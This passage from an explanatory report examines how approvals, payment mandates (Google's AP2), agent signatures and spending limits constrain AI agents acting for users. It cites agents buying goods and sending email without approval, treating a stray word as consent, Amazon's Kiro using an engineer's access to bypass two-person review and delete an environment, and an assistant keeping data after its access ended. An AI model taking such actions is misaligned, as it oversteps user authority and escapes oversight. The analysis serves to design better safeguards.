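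An approval also needs to cover something specific. In one replication, an attacker altered a tool after the user had approved it. The agent caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was attached to the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it was attached to a code computed from the tool's description, which the harness checked at every call. Specific approvals also matter when there is no attacker. The university laboratory's agent took the single word "continué" as approval, whereas a harness that accepted approval only for a specific command would have stopped for confirmation.

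### The cost in unfinished tasks

An agent that has to wait for approval may not finish its task. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26 per cent) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40 per cent) without a defence. Wang, Alam and colleagues think the agent either stopped at the confirmation or was refused a step the task needed. It completed a larger share of tasks with data-flow tracking (18 of 27) and tool-layer checks (57 of 120).

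This drop may be partly or wholly chance. With only 27 sessions, the margin of error around 26 per cent runs from about 13 to 45 per cent, which includes the rate without a defence. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without; Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 21 of 27 with it and 154 of 234 without. The two groups contain different replications, and the tasks with confirmation may have been easier. Confirmation itself probably didn't make the models more capable. The study therefore gives no reliable estimate of how confirmation affects task completion, and it didn't measure how much of the user's time confirmation takes.

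### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

When a user confirms a purchase inside an assistant, the shop receives no evidence of the approval. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide that evidence. According to PPC Land, version 0.2 followed on 28 April 2026 and added support for purchases that an agent makes while its user is away. Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The alliance's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, sees AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a related technology from Mastercard, as a step towards a common basis for trust in payments by agents.

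Under AP2, the user approves a purchase by signing documents called mandates. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two types. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either type can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, authorising one particular basket. A user who is present sees the final basket and signs closed mandates, while a user who will be away signs open ones in advance.

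Suppose someone wants a wooden train set for a nephew, for at most $40 including delivery, and will be away when the agent finds one. Following the flow in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent turns the request into limits that a program can check: a wooden train set, no more than $40 in total, paid with a particular card, by Friday. It repeats them back to the user.
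2. The user reads the limits on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, and confirms them with a fingerprint. The software signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
3. The user leaves. The agent finds a set for $32 with $6 delivery, and the shop sends it a signed description of the basket.
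4. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket. They include a hash of the description, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text.
5. The company that holds the user's card details receives the payment mandates. Its software checks the $38 total and the card against the user's limits, then issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The shop receives the token and the checkout mandates. Its software checks that the basket is the one it described and that it meets the user's limits, then requests the payment.
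7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket. The processor and the shop return signed receipts.

If the shop offered only a $12 courier, the total would be $44 and the card company would have to refuse at step 5. A shop that can't tell whether the basket meets the request can also require the user to come back and confirm.

Each company sees only part of the transaction. The shop needs to know that the user asked for a train set, but not that they were willing to pay $40. The card company needs the amount and the hash, but not the contents of the basket.

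If the user later disputes the purchase, an investigator can check that the signatures and hashes in the mandates and receipts match. If they do, the records prove which limits someone signed, which basket the shop offered, and that the payment was for that basket, but not that the limits reflected what the user wanted. If the signed mandate allowed any toy under $40 and the agent bought a drum, the record would favour the shop. Luitel proposes that the agent's provider also keep the user's original words, so that an investigator could compare them with the limits.

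The record is even weaker evidence when the user and the provider disagree about whether the user approved a payment. AP2 allows a variant in which the provider signs with its own key after obtaining the user's consent, so the signature proves only that the provider vouched for the approval. AP2 also doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the records, or how anyone retrieves them.

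### Purchases that never reach the protocol

Under AP2, the shop and the card company must check the user's signed limits before any money moves. In the shirt example from Luitel's Fortune article, the user had forbidden any purchase. If that user has signed no mandate, a shop that requires one will refuse the order. Fortune's headline for the article, that Google's tracking is "no help when it buys something you didn't approve", is therefore unfair to AP2.

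The criticism is correct for purchases made outside the protocol. Operator bought Fowler's eggs through Instacart's ordinary web pages, which did not require a mandate. As long as shops offer an ordinary checkout, an agent with a saved login can use it, and AP2 will neither stop nor record the purchase.

AP2's limits also have to be ones a program can check, such as "no more than $40" rather than "a present he would like". The specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, and a user who signs the resulting limits without reading them is in much the same position as Smith with his basket. AP2 also forbids the agent to present an approval for a second purchase unless the first was rejected. Shops can't see each other's orders, so the company that holds the card is best placed to notice a breach.

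Luitel proposes that the agent's provider sign a record of each task's limits, including "no purchase", and that shops check it at checkout. Official standards for this may take time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft paper on agents' identity and permissions in February 2026, but its initial project covers only agents inside organisations.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose automatic compensation for purchases that get past such checks, in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. The provider deposits money and makes promises that a program can check, such as that the agent will make no payment above a cap or to a merchant outside an approved list. The harness records every tool call. A user who suspects a breach posts a bond and files a claim, and an independent verifier runs the check on the recorded calls. If the agent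 broke the promise, the user gets a fixed payout and the bond back.

On three sets of test tasks, this prototype detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one. The share rose to 79.8 per cent when the researchers changed the harness to record approvals and other relevant facts as structured data. False alarms were around 7 per cent in both versions. The first version missed more violations because many agents keep a user's approval only as a sentence in a conversation, which a program can't easily check. In this scheme, an approval counts only if it came before the action and covers the same tool and inputs. Benning never answered her approval link, so she would have had a straightforward claim if Instinct had promised to wait for an answer. But providers don't have to make such a promise, and a provider with unreliable agents has less reason to make one.

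### Signatures, blocks and charges at the website

A website can apply its own checks only if it recognises that an agent is visiting. Google is testing cryptographic signatures for Google-Agent that follow a proposed protocol called Web Bot Auth, according to TollBit's *Google Just Told the Web What's Coming* (2026). The agent's operator publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key. The website uses the public key to check that the signature was made with the private one. Google also publishes the network addresses that Google-Agent uses.

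The signature identifies the operator but doesn't show what the user approved. An agent could sign every request properly and still buy the wrong swimsuit or fill in a stranger's contact form. The stranger could, however, use the signature to identify which company to complain to.

A site that can identify an agent can block it, restrict it to some pages or charge it. Unlike a line in robots.txt, a block at the server doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. With TollBit, a publisher sets up a separate address for agents and can charge them by use. By TollBit's count, the share of AI users who clicked through to a publisher's site fell from 0.8 to 0.27 per cent during 2025, which helps to explain the interest in charging. A shop may prefer to let agents in free, because, as TollBit acknowledges, an agent that completes a purchase might be worth more to a site than a human visitor.

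Charging agents for each page they read could make ordinary research expensive. If an agent reads forty pages to find a quiet dishwasher, at one cent a page, the answer costs 40 cents, and 10,000 similar questions cost $4,000. An assistant's provider would have to raise its prices or have the assistant read fewer pages. Google could afford this more easily than a small start-up. A person who runs OpenClaw at home may have no recognised operator to sign requests, so a site that admitted only signed agents from known companies would reject their agent even if it behaved well. Such a site could also reject a cloud service that reads pages aloud to blind users.

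Blocking also favours agents that look like Chrome over those that identify themselves, which are easy to refuse. TollBit counted nearly 40 companies that help scrapers avoid detection. In April 2026 it argued that companies that disguise their agents might face lawsuits, and cited the court order that barred Perplexity's Comet from Amazon. An appeals court lifted that order in August, so the legal risk now looks smaller.

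### How often an agent should ask

The argument for more approvals is that a single question would have prevented most of the unapproved messages and purchases. Stanton could have checked the email in a few seconds, but the agent didn't ask, and she lost confidence in the product. However, people who approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues list as one of four ways an approval step can fail. The agent can also skip the step, as Operator did, or assume the authority of the person who was supposed to give approval, or the one operation that matters may have no approval step.

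They cite earlier research on automation as evidence that people stop paying attention, but they don't measure this in people using agents. Their most striking example is a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The car's Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes of the trip, and the driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He had used the system for months without trouble. Driving is only loosely comparable to approving a shopping basket, but this case shows that repeated warnings don't guarantee attention.

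The effect of adding approvals depends on two quantities. If *c* is the share of unwanted actions that trigger a request, and *s* is the share of those requests that the user reads and rejects, approvals stop a fraction

*c* × *s*

of the unwanted actions. Suppose an assistant asks about every step, so that *c* is 100 per cent, but its weary user catches only 30 per cent of the bad ones. Approvals then stop 30 per cent. If it asks only before payments, deletions and messages to new people, *c* might fall to 80 per cent while *s* rises to 90, and approvals would stop 72 per cent. These figures are invented, and the right balance depends on how quickly *s* falls as requests multiply. The simulated user in the ROGUE-AI tests was designed to have an *s* of 100 per cent, so those tests can't help to find it.

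Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that users need controls between delegating everything and approving every step. Users should be able to set limits before the agent starts, stop it while it works, and reverse what it did. In the incidents they studied, people often regained control only from outside the product. Summer Yue had to run to her computer to stop her agent, and in Germany the police entered a man's flat to unplug an Alexa speaker that was playing music at two in the morning. Companies sometimes lacked finer controls too. When Figma's design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app, the company switched off the whole feature.

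A restriction typed into a prompt is a poor substitute for a check outside the conversation, they argue, because the agent weighs it against its other instructions. A better control would have been to run Operator in a mode that could only report what it found, which would have given Fowler a list of eggs. AP2's open mandate is another intermediate control, since one approval covers any purchase within its limits. A mail account could also hold each of the agent's messages for ten minutes and notify the user, who would need to act only if something was wrong.

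Reversal is the hardest check to add afterwards, because whether an action can be undone depends on what it left intact. Bird's agent couldn't restore the stranger's place on the waiting list, and an undo button in OpenClaw wouldn't have changed that. The weakness of spending limits is that users may not set them, and nobody in the payment cases is known to have done so. A low default that users can raise would protect them even if they did nothing.

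### What companies changed

Companies have responded to incidents with safeguards that vary widely in strength. Replit's separate databases protect live data even if the agent repeats its mistake. OpenAI promised stricter confirmations for Operator, but these may still depend on the model's judgement.

Amazon tightened its review rules after an outage in December 2025. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, its coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for such changes. Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, and an AWS service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not the agent. The two explanations are compatible, since the agent needed the engineer's access to bypass the approval.

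Spear Street, the company behind Instinct, has disclosed the least. It made changes after Stanton's email, but it's unclear which actions they prevent. The harness may now block unapproved emails, or the company may only have told the model to ask first.

The AI Incident Database lists another Instinct incident from August 2026. The assistant reportedly summarised a founder's emails after its access to the Google account had ended, because it had kept copies. Stanton also disconnected her email, which would have stopped Instinct from sending anything more from her account but would not by itself have deleted any data it had already stored.
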